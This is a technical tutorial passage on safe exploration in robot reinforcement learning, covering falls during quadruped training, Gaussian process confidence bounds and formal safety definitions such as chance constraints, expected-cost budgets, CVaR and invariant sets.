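# How robots can learn better controllers without catastrophic failures

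## How robots learn controllers, and why avoiding failure requires prior knowledge

A controller, or policy, is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Engineers can write one by hand from the physics of the machine. In reinforcement learning, the robot finds one by trial and error. It acts, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make well-scored behaviour more likely. A robot that tries movements with unknown effects will sometimes fall over, hit something or drive a joint past its limit. Safe exploration is the study of how a robot can learn by trying new behaviour while meeting a safety requirement throughout the learning process, not only at the end.

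### A quadruped learns to walk

The HoneyBadger, a four-legged robot from MAB Robotics, weighs 12 kg, is 60 cm long and has twelve motorized joints, three per leg. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) taught it to walk by training on the physical robot. Their set-up contains all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, from the angle of each knee to the grip of the floor. The robot observes only some of it: joint angles and velocities, the acceleration and rotation of its trunk, the direction of gravity, and a rather unreliable estimate of its own speed. In the simpler of the two schemes tested, an action is a set of twelve target joint angles. The controller issues these 40 times a second, and a basic motor loop tracks them. After every action, a program computes the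 reward. Here the reward is highest when the trunk moves forward at between one and two times the target speed, and the program deducts for twisting, tilting and high motor torque. An episode runs from a starting pose until the robot falls or its time runs out, and a reset returns it to a starting pose. Resets take no effort in a simulator, but a person had to reset the HoneyBadger by hand.

Learning to walk forward took 20,000 actions, or about eight minutes of movement, though interruptions stretched the sessions to 17 to 30 minutes. The table gives the number of falls in each training run. The "built-in trot" is the other scheme, in which the controller only adjusts a stepping pattern supplied by the designers. The first row shows an older learning algorithm for comparison.

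| Place and task | What the controller sets | Falls | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, forward (older algorithm) | Joint angles | 43 | 0.013 m/s |
| Office, forward | Joint angles | 15 | 0.85 m/s |
| Office, forward | Built-in trot | 38 | 0.3 m/s |
| Cobblestones, forward | Joint angles | 19 | 0.25 m/s |
| Cobblestones, forward | Built-in trot | 39 | 0.33 m/s |
| Cobblestones, any direction | Joint angles | 6 | None |
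| Cobblestones, any direction | Built-in trot | 43 | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways |

In the run with only six falls, the robot learned nothing useful and ended up standing still, so a count of failures means little without a measure of performance. The built-in trot led to no falls in simulation, but on the real robot it kept pushing joints towards their limits and setting off safety triggers, which led to many of the falls. This difference between how a simulator and the real machine respond to the same action is called the sim-to-real gap, and it is a main reason for learning on hardware.

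### Why trial and error produces failures

The HoneyBadger's algorithm is model-free, which means that it never predicts what the robot will do next. It learns a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. When the robot moves from s to a new state s′ and collects reward r, the algorithm shifts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the controller would choose next and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. It then nudges the controller towards actions with higher Q. All this works only if the data contain varied actions, so the algorithm adds random noise to the controller's choices. A fall lowers Q for the actions that led up to it. Before the first such fall, nothing in the data marks those actions as bad. The algorithm finds out that a lunge topples the robot by recording a lunge that toppled the robot.

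Berkenkamp (2019) explains in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that randomness ensures the robot eventually tries every action, which is how it finds the best ones but also why it is likely to break a safety requirement on the way. The robot can also discover risky behavior before safer behavior. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a quadruped learned to walk on hardware in about 20 minutes. After five minutes it inched forward unsteadily. Within ten it took fairly large steps but could not keep its balance, and after fifteen it adopted a more conservative gait that kept it upright.

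Training a robot in the real world can require a lot of human labour. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) says a robot needs hundreds or even thousands of attempts, and mentions an earlier system that required more than a hundred manual resets just to walk on flat ground. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a study with a robot arm, still lists failures caused by random exploration and requiring human intervention as a major barrier to real-world learning. *SEVI* (2026) likewise describes long hardware sessions under continuous human monitoring.

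One way to reduce failures is to learn faster. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two simulated humanoid robots and found that, in the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk. Combining stiffer joint control with left-right mirroring of recorded steps, which let each step be used twice, cut the average number of falls from over 2,000 to about 440. Learning from less data therefore prevents failures by shortening the period in which most of them happen. But 440 falls would still be a lot for a physical humanoid, since each one wears the hardware and requires a reset. Faster learning also doesn't provide evidence that the next untried action is safe.

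In principle, model-based reinforcement learning lets a robot predict whether an action is safe before trying it. The algorithm uses the robot's data to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action (PILCO, described in a later section, is the classic example). It can then reject any action that the model predicts would make the robot fall over. However, a learned model tends to be least accurate where the robot has no data, and exploration takes the robot to exactly those states. A prediction is therefore of little use for safety without a measure of how reliable it is.

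### Noise, model uncertainty and confidence bounds

A robot's predictions can be wrong because of noise or because of model uncertainty. Noise (aleatoric uncertainty) makes the robot end up in a slightly different place each time it repeats the same movement from the same pose, and more data does not remove it. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) is what the learner does not know about the dynamics but could find out. For example, a quadruped's footing on loose gravel stays noisy however long it practises, but a quadruped that has never stepped on ice could reduce its model uncertainty about ice by taking a few steps. Where model uncertainty is high, the robot has something to learn but may also meet an unknown danger.

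A Gaussian process is a statistical model that keeps track of this. For every input it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation. The designer chooses a kernel k(a, a′), a function that sets how closely the values at two inputs should resemble each other, and which usually falls off with distance. Suppose the robot has measured an unknown function f at n inputs, with results y that contain noise of variance s². If the prediction before any data is zero everywhere, the predicted value and variance at a new input a are

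μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(a)

Here k(a) lists the kernel values between a and each measured input, K is the table of kernel values among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at k(a, a) and decreases as measurements provide information about a. The results y do not appear in the variance, so the model's confidence depends on where the robot has measured, not on what it found.

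Two measurements are enough to see this at work. Let a be the length of a step in units of 10 cm, and let f(a) be the forward tilt of the trunk during the step, as a fraction of the tilt at which the robot topples. A value above 1 means a fall. Take k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)²/2) and s² = 0.01. The robot has stepped on the spot (a = 0, tilt 0.2) and has taken one 10 cm step (a = 1, tilt 0.8). The kernel value between these two inputs is 0.607, and (K + s²I)⁻¹ y works out at (−0.434, 1.053). For a 5 cm step both kernel values are 0.882, so the predicted tilt is 0.882 × (−0.434 + 1.053) = 0.55. The same arithmetic for longer steps gives:

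| Step length | Predicted tilt μ | Standard deviation σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 20 cm | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.07 |
| 30 cm | 0.14 | 0.99 | 2.11 |

The 30 cm step has the safest-looking prediction only because it is far from the data, where the prediction falls back to its starting value of zero and the standard deviation rises back to 1. The last column accounts for this uncertainty with an upper confidence bound, which is the prediction plus a factor β (here 2) times the standard deviation. A learner that allows only steps whose bound stays below 1 will take the 5 cm step and reject the others.

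How large should β be? If the kernel suits the function, β = 2 covers the truth about 95% of the time at any single input. A safety guarantee needs more, namely that with probability at least 1 − δ the error |f(a) − μ(a)| stays within βσ(a) at every input and at every stage of learning. Berkenkamp calls a model with this property well-calibrated. One formula that achieves it, from Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is

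β = B + √(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

where γₙ measures the most that n measurements could reveal about the function, d is the number of state variables to predict, and B is a limit on how complicated the function may be. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the step-length example needs a β of about 5. The bound for the 5 cm step then rises to 1.5, and the robot must refuse even a step shorter than one it has already survived. Guarantees of this sort cost a lot of caution early on. Nor can anyone read B off the data. The designer has to supply it.

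Gaussian processes become slow with many measurements, so larger problems usually call for an ensemble of neural networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. The networks agree where data are plentiful because they all have to fit them. Where data are scarce, their predictions can differ, and the spread can be used as σ. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) observe in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that any well-calibrated model can be used for safety. An ensemble may not be well calibrated, however, because its networks can all agree and still be wrong. Vignola and colleagues prove their safety result for Gaussian processes and use ensembles as a practical variant for larger tasks. Running several models also takes time, which *SEVI* lists as a drawback for a robot that must react immediately.

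### Two worlds that look the same until it is too late

No algorithm can replace a number like B by learning from data alone which actions are fatal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads into a trap, a state with reward 0 for ever. In a second world, the two actions swap roles. Before its first action the learner has no data, so it chooses in the same way in both worlds, and whichever action it favours leads into the trap in one of them. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) uses a similar example to show that if each action is equally likely to be the good one, the expected loss over T steps is at least T/2, half of the total possible reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the idea to a 2005 work by Hutter.

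A real robot usually knows at least one harmless action, such as standing still. Suppose it has never tried a long stride, which would double its walking speed in world A but wreck it beyond repair in world B. The worlds are otherwise identical. Let p be the probability that the robot ever takes the stride. Nothing it observes beforehand can distinguish the worlds, so p is the same in both. The robot destroys itself with probability p in world B and misses the better gait with probability 1 − p in world A, so lowering one probability raises the other. More data about standing still or a larger network would not change this. A robot that learns only from its own data can stay safe by never trying anything new, but it cannot guarantee both safety and improvement.

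Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Unless near-perfect reward is available forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach any state in which it could be destroyed. The HoneyBadger avoided this outcome because somebody stood by to pick it up,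 which works for a 12 kg robot in an office but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, two of Kosoy's examples.

These worlds are contrived, since in practice a 21 cm stride does not behave completely differently from a 20 cm one. The theorems apply only to a learner that rules nothing out in advance, so they do not apply to one that assumes neighbouring strides behave alike. But that assumption is knowledge about the world, and the learner cannot have got it from strides it has not taken.

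The knowledge may also come from a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm with access to a mentor either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, if it asks in unfamiliar situations and carries the answers over to similar states. The paper describes this learner as starting with no prior knowledge, which is true of the environment's dynamics. However, someone must still provide a competent mentor and a sound measure of similarity, which take the place of prior knowledge.

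### What every method has to supply

The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes safe learning as a function that takes prior knowledge and data and outputs a controller. It splits the robot's dynamics into a part the designer knows beforehand and a part the robot must learn, and it stresses that any guarantee can only come from the assumptions. Following a robot through its first few actions helps show what the prior knowledge has to contain.

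Before its first action, the robot has no data, so it needs a safe starting point. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call the task hopeless without one and give their learner a set of states already known to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues require a controller that keeps the robot stable in some small region around its target state. An engineer can often design such a controller from a rough physical model, because most models are accurate near the resting position and become less accurate farther from it. Vignola and colleagues require at least one controller that stays within the safety limit, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that the prior knowledge allows.

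A robot can learn about untried actions from the safe ones it has tried only if it assumes something about how they are related. The usual assumption is a limit on how fast safety changes, known as Lipschitz continuity, which means that the safety values of two states at distance D differ by at most L × D for some constant L. Turchetta and colleagues turn this into a rule. If safety requires a value of at least h, and the lower confidence bound at a visited state is l, then every state within a distance of (l − h)/L counts as safe. With l = 0.9, h = 0.5 and L = 2 per metre, one measurement establishes that every state within 20 cm is safe. The robot can then move to the edge of that circle and measure again to extend the safe area. If L is set too low, the rule counts dangerous states as safe, and if it is set too high, the robot stays near where it began. The assumption fits legged robots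 poorly, because a foot that strikes the ground changes the robot's motion almost instantly.

A robot can also apply what it learns in one situation to a distant one if the two have similar dynamics. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. The low rope may be far from the high one, but the walker moves along both in the same way, so practice on one teaches the walker about the other. The paper's learner receives, as prior knowledge, a limit on how much the dynamics of any two such situations can differ.

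The tightrope also shows why these assumptions are not yet sufficient. A walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen has broken no safety requirement, but can no longer prevent the fall. The robot must therefore stay in states from which it can recover. Turchetta and colleagues allow a new state only if the robot can both reach it and return from it through safe states. Berkenkamp and colleagues confine learning to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current controller brings the robot back to its target. Both methods preserve safety one action at a time. Suppose a known controller can keep the robot safe from its current state, and the robot may take a new action only if the same is true of every next state within the confidence bounds. Then, as long as the bounds are right, a known controller can still keep the robot safe after every action.

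Giving a robot a way to return to safety can make a large difference on hardware. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a separate safe controller protected a quadruped while it learned. The robot collected 45 minutes of training data for a more efficient gait without falling, and fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. The comparison with the HoneyBadger is not fair, because this robot did not have to learn to walk from scratch, but a good starting point is also a form of prior knowledge.

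Designers still supply much of this prior knowledge by hand. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method that reduces falls in simulation, relies on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can fail.

The methods in the following sections differ mostly in where they get the starting point, the assumption about untried actions and the way back, and in which form of safety they provide. The next section defines the main forms. Safe Bayesian optimization starts with controller settings that already work, assumes that similar settings perform similarly, and relies on a reset between trials as the way back. Methods that grow a region of attraction or keep a cautious fallback policy available compute the way back from a learned model and extend it as they collect data. Safety filters apply the chain argument to each action the robot proposes. Penalties and learned danger estimates require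 less initial knowledge, but the robot learns partly from failures. The first safe controller has to come from a simulator, recorded data or a person.

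## What counts as safe: the formal definitions

An instruction such as "don't hit the wall" is too vague for a learning algorithm. It doesn't specify whether a collision must be impossible or only unlikely, whether the limit applies to a step, an episode or the whole of training, or whether a light touch is as bad as a crash. Researchers answer these questions differently, so the same robot can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept.

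### Rules that must hold at every step

The strictest definition is a hard constraint. The designer writes a function g that is positive whenever the robot breaks a rule, and requires

g(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action. For a delivery robot, g might be 0.5 m minus the distance to the nearest person. A limit on motor torque has the same form, and a robot with several rules has one function for each.

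The right g depends on the task. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys robots that grind surfaces, insert pegs or massage people. These jobs require contact, so instead of forbidding it, designers limit the size of the force, how fast it rises, and the total impulse of an impact. For robots that work beside people, standards such as ISO/TS 15066 help set the acceptable forces and speeds.

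A hard constraint must never be violated, whatever the reward. Guaranteeing this requires a limit on everything that could disturb the robot. If random pushes follow a bell curve, a push of any size is possible, so no controller can be certain to keep the robot within bounds. Robust control, a branch of engineering that designs for the worst case, therefore assumes that disturbances stay inside a known set. Brunke and colleagues note that this usually leads to poor performance, because the controller must always allow for the worst disturbance in the set, however rare.

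### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint accepts that failure is possible and limits its probability. It comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. The joint version covers a whole episode:

P(g(sₜ, aₜ) > 0 at some step t) ≤ q

The per-step version applies the limit to each step separately:

P(g(sₜ, aₜ) > 0) ≤ q for each step t

Suppose a robot has a failure probability of 0.001 at each step, and the steps are independent. The probability that it completes a 1,000-step episode without failing is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it fails in about 63% of episodes. The HoneyBadger takes 40 actions a second, so 1,000 steps last 25 seconds.

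To keep the risk of failure over a whole episode below 5%, a designer can use the union bound: the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. For an episode of 1,000 steps, this gives a limit of 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005 per step. The bound holds whether or not failures at different steps are independent. If they are, the true risk at this limit is 4.9%, so the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary.

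The union bound can be far too cautious when violations cluster. Suppose one episode in 1,000 takes the robot into a forbidden zone for 100 steps, and the other episodes have no violations. The probability of a violation in an episode is 0.001, but the per-step probabilities add up to 0.1, a hundred times more. Designers often accept this overcaution. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the joint constraint as a hard problem that most work replaces with an approximation. One common approximation limits the expected number of unsafe steps, which equals the sum of the per-step probabilities.

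When a single failure would end the run, such as a humanoid breaking its hip, the joint chance constraint comes closest to what an owner wants to know, because it limits the probability of any failure during the run. It works even when noise is unbounded. But it doesn't account for severity, so a scratched casing counts as much as a destroyed robot unless the designer sets a separate probability limit for each.

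### A budget for the average cost

Severity enters if each violation has a price. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a), which is never negative, to the usual reward r(s, a). The learner must find a controller π that solves

maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, Σ sums over the steps of one episode, and d is the budget. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. In its navigation tasks, each step adds 1 to the total for every kind of violation occurring at that step. In its running tasks, each step above a speed limit adds 1. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a budget of 25 throughout.

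This definition is popular because it is tractable. Cost and reward are both sums over an episode, so an algorithm that can estimate one can estimate the other. The standard approach, known as the Lagrangian method, maximizes

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

and adjusts the penalty weight λ as it goes. The weight rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward has to guess how much reward a collision is worth, whereas here the designer states the budget and the algorithm finds the weight. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, see a further advantage in keeping the two quantities apart: the learner cannot make up for harmful behaviour with a high reward.

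A controller can meet a limit on average cost and still fail badly in some episodes. If it incurs a cost of 500 in 5% of episodes and none in the rest, its average cost is 0.05 × 500 = 25, which exactly meets the budget. In Safety-Gymnasium, a cost of 500 could mean spending half the episode inside a hazard. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to expected-cost limits in general because they let a controller offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. The Lagrangian method doesn't prevent this, because λ responds only to the average.

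Many versions of the definition, including the one Wendl and colleagues use, also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts about 1/150 as much as the same collision at the start. A robot's owner has no reason to prefer late collisions, though such discounting may be reasonable for money.

How serious these objections are depends on what the cost measures. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot incurs a cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the episode ends if it comes within a shorter collision distance. A budget on the average cost suits near misses or motor heat much better than crashes. Alternatively, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to a crash, end the episode there and not discount costs. The expected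 cost is then the probability of a crash, so a budget of 0.05 is the same as a joint chance constraint of 5%.

### Limits on the worst episodes

Risk measures look at the bad end of the distribution. The most common is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. In practice, an evaluator runs 100 episodes, sorts them by cost and, for α = 0.1, averages the ten most expensive. (Some papers, including the navigation study just mentioned, write α for the share left out, so that their 0.9 means 0.1 here.)

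For the controller that costs 500 in 5% of episodes, the worst tenth is half disasters and half clean runs, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 250, ten times the budget. At α = 0.05 it is 500. No controller with the same average can do worse on this measure, since *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the bound

CVaR_α ≤ (average cost) / α

and the example reaches it exactly.

Trained controllers can come close to this extreme. Tetteh and Fleming ran the finished controllers of five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks and found that none kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. On the PointGoal1 task, constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known algorithm for average budgets, had an average cost of 19, under the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. CPO had also learned little. Its return (total reward) was 2.9, while three other algorithms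 reached returns of about 25 by exceeding the budget on average as well. Tetteh and Fleming also trained a controller specifically to limit bad episodes, and on another task its cost averaged 20 overall and 204 in the worst tenth.

Stricter training did not help in these navigation tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1, the return fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. In three of the four running tasks, their method met the limit in every training run. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it brought both the average and the worst-tenth cost to zero with a high return. They suggest that the limit is achievable when episodes that are both safe and well rewarded occur often. However, at least one method met the limit in every running task, but none did in any navigation task, so other differences between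 the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

A limit on CVaR can still allow a disaster. If the costs of the worst ten of 100 episodes must average at most 25, one episode can have a cost of 250 as long as the other 99 have none. CVaR also adds nothing when failure is all-or-nothing. If a crash has a cost of 1 and happens with probability p < α, CVaR is p/α, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting p.

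A designer can exclude even a single high-cost episode by requiring the total cost to stay within d with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this into a rule for each step, under which the next action's cost may not exceed the remaining budget. If d is 25 and the robot has accumulated a cost of 20, it may add at most 5 more. The robot has to treat the remaining budget as part of its state, since the same action can be acceptable early in an episode and forbidden later.

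The table applies four of these definitions to three invented controllers, with a budget of 25 and a 5% limit on the probability of any violation.

| Controller | Average cost ≤ 25 | Any violation in ≤ 5% of episodes | Worst-tenth average ≤ 25 | Total never above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 500 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | Yes (25) | Yes (5%) | No (250) | No |
| Costs 20 in every episode | Yes (20) | No (100%) | Yes (20) | Yes |
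| Costs 100 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | Yes (1) | Yes (1%) | Yes (10) | No |

All three controllers fail a hard constraint, which forbids any violation. The best one depends on what a unit of cost represents. If it is a moment of mild overheating, the second controller is fine and the first may burn out a motor. If it is a blow to a bystander, the second controller is the worst of the three, even though the only other test it fails is the chance constraint.

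### Keeping a way out

The definitions so far count violations, but a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a wheeled robot might be driving at 2 m/s towards a wall half a metre away, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second. It needs v²/(2b) = 1 m to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking rate, so it can no longer avoid the wall. If the designer checks the constraint only until the end of an episode, an episode that ends at this moment could count as safe.

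Invariance closes this gap. A set of states Ω is invariant if the robot can be kept inside it for ever. Formally, for every state s in Ω there must be an action a such that

f(s, a, w) is in Ω for every disturbance w in D

where f gives the next state and D is the set of disturbances that the designer allows for. For the robot and the wall, Ω contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b). Braking uses up distance at exactly the rate at which it reduces the stopping distance, so a robot that starts in Ω can always stay there. If the floor might be slippery and the brakes might manage only 1 m/s every second, the robot has to keep 2 m clear instead of 1 m. This is where worst-case definitions become expensive. The robot keeps the extra metre on dry floors too, until it has learned which floors are dry. Safety filters, the subject of a later section, compute such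 sets and keep the robot inside them.

Stability is an older idea from control theory. A controller is stable around a target state s* if the robot stays close to s* after a small disturbance, and asymptotically stable if it also returns there. The region of attraction contains every starting state from which it returns:

{s₀ : sₜ → s* as t → ∞}

Engineers usually prove that a state belongs to this region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step. The definition fits robots that balance or hover, and it lets them learn inside the region as long as the controller there keeps working. But it covers only where the robot ends up. A drone can hit an obstacle on the way back to its hovering point, so avoiding obstacles also requires keeping the whole path inside the allowed states.

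A robot can also be perfectly intact and still be stuck. A rover at the bottom of a crater that it cannot climb may sit there undamaged for ever, which satisfies invariance, but it will learn nothing more. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return. The rover starts from a home state s₀ and explores with a controller π. At a random time T someone recalls it, and it switches to a return controller. Exploring with π is safe at level p if some return controller satisfies

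P(the robot reaches s₀ from s_T) ≥ p

The probability covers the time of the recall, the randomness of the motion and the robot's uncertainty about the dynamics.

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires a single return controller that works across the possible worlds with high enough probability. They show that several simpler, seemingly equivalent definitions fail. Listing safe states and actions fails because the same action in the same state can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on what the robot does afterwards and how often it repeats the action. Requiring only that a way home exists fails because the robot may not know which way that is. If the way out of a valley is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, a way home exists in both, but the robot could choose the wrong one and might not be able to recover.

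Averaging the possible worlds into one model is also a mistake, because it treats model uncertainty as if it were noise. Suppose a rover's model gives a 50% probability that a slope is climbable. In the averaged model, each attempt independently succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%. In reality the slope is either climbable or not. If the first attempt fails because it isn't, the other nine will fail too, so the rover's chance of getting home stays at 50%.

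Moldovan and Abbeel tested their definition on a simulated rover exploring 2 km by 1 km of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured progress by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
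| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 1.00 | Exploration impossible |

The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, and a rover that used the averaged model did no better, even at a safety level of 0.98. Here a safety requirement more than doubled what the rover learned. But raising the level from 0.70 to 0.98 cut its progress by almost four fifths, and requiring certainty prevented it from exploring at all.

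The definition has two problems. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. In one of their small examples, this condition doubled the estimated risk. The level also applies to each plan separately, which causes the per-step problem again. Their rover replans after every step, and at a level of 0.98 each plan may take a new 2% risk, so the risk over a long mission can be much higher.

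A robot that is able to return can still be damaged on the way, so later work adds a constraint on each state. For example, the rule of Turchetta and colleagues from the previous section admits a new state only if the robot can reach it and return through safe states. Applying the rule until it admits no more states gives the largest region that any learner could explore without risking an unsafe state. This region is a useful standard for judging an algorithm, which is too cautious if it explores much less.

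Their version assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads and is unsure only about which places are safe. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend it to a robot that may skid, by requiring that the robot cannot leave the safe states on the way out or back. They still assume that the robot knows the probabilities of skidding. Roderick and colleagues point out that Moldovan and Abbeel's robot must also have prior knowledge of how to compute the dynamics from what it can see, for example whether it can climb a slope of a given steepness.

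### Three levels of guarantee

Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels.

- **Level I, encouraged.** The robot may exceed a constraint by some amount, g(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ε, but pays a penalty that grows with ε. This level also includes limits on the expected total cost.
- **Level II, probabilistic.** The robot satisfies each constraint with probability at least p at every step.
- **Level III, guaranteed.** The robot satisfies every constraint at every step.

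One robot can have constraints at different levels. For example, its motors might have hard torque limits while its distance from a shelf is only a soft constraint. Brunke and colleagues find that methods that start with a dynamics model typically reach Level II or III, while reinforcement learning without one tends to stay at Level I.

The levels describe the form of a guarantee, and a higher level does not always mean fewer failures. With p = 0.999, a Level II robot may fail in 63% of its 1,000-step episodes, while a Level I robot that keeps its expected number of falls per episode below 0.05 falls in at most 5% of episodes. Comparing two methods therefore requires knowing each guarantee's numerical limit and the length of time it covers, as well as its level.

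### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Each definition above can apply to the finished controller alone or to every controller the robot runs while learning. The formula looks the same in both cases, so the difference is easy to miss. Tetteh and Fleming's controller for HalfCheetah had zero cost in its final tests, but its training began with 10,000 random actions. Those actions don't matter in a simulator, where safety of the final controller may be all a designer needs, but on hardware they alone could destroy the robot.

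For safe exploration, the constraint has to hold in every learning episode n:

J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for n = 1, …, N

Wendl and colleagues contrast this with performance, which may be poor while the robot is still learning. Safety during training is a much harder requirement to meet. Of the methods Wachi and colleagues list that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. A few others have one for the final controller, and most have none. Nearly all the listed methods for constraints at every step have guarantees during training. This is partly because the robot can check a rule for single actions before it moves, whereas it must predict the rest of the episode to check an expected total.

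More recently, Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues have each proved that, with high probability, every controller their learner runs during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. The "high probability" is the chance that the whole guarantee holds, which depends on whether the learned model's confidence bounds contain the truth. Even if it holds, it limits only each controller's average cost, so an individual run can still go over the budget, as Vignola and colleagues stress.

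The averages also add up over training. If d is 0.01 falls per episode and the robot learns for 1,000 episodes, it may fall ten times on average without breaking the guarantee. To keep the chance of even one fall below 5% over the same training, with 1,000 steps per episode, the union bound allows a failure probability of only 1 in 20 million per step. Nobody could confirm a figure that small by testing a robot directly, so a designer who needs it must rely on a proof and its assumptions.

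### Choosing a definition

Wachi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which requiring safety with probability 1 usually gives more safety but less reward than limiting an average. For wear, heat and near misses, where damage builds up gradually, a limit on the average or on the worst episodes is usually enough. For falls and collisions that end the learning, the designer needs a limit on their probability over all of training, or an invariant set. A robot that works out of reach of people must also be able to return home. The table lists what each definition still allows and the methods that aim to meet it.

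| Definition | Requirement | What it still permits | Methods that aim at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | No violation at any step | A state at the end of the episode from which failure is certain | Robust control, safety filters |
| Joint chance constraint | Probability of any violation in an episode at most q | Rare failures of any severity | Planning with approximate risk limits |
| Per-step chance constraint | Probability of violation at most q at each step | Frequent failures over long episodes | Predictive control with a Gaussian process model |
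| Expected-cost budget | Average total cost at most d | Rare disasters | Lagrangian methods and CPO; during learning, Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues |
| Conditional value at risk | Average cost of the worst share α at most d | A single very costly episode | Algorithms that learn the whole distribution of costs |
| Strict total budget | Total cost never above d | Any violations that fit the budget | Tracking the remaining budget |
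| Stability | Robot returns to its target state | Collisions on the way back | Berkenkamp and colleagues' growing region of attraction |
| Invariance | Robot can stay in a safe set for ever | Getting stuck | Safety filters based on barrier functions or reachability |
| Ability to return | Robot can get home with probability at least p | Damage on the way, unless a constraint forbids it | Moldovan and Abbeel; with state constraints, Turchetta and colleagues and Shinde and colleagues |

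## Learning a model of the robot from little data

Learning from fewer trials gives a robot fewer chances to fail. A robot that fails in 1% of its trials has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 trials, but only an 18% chance in 20.

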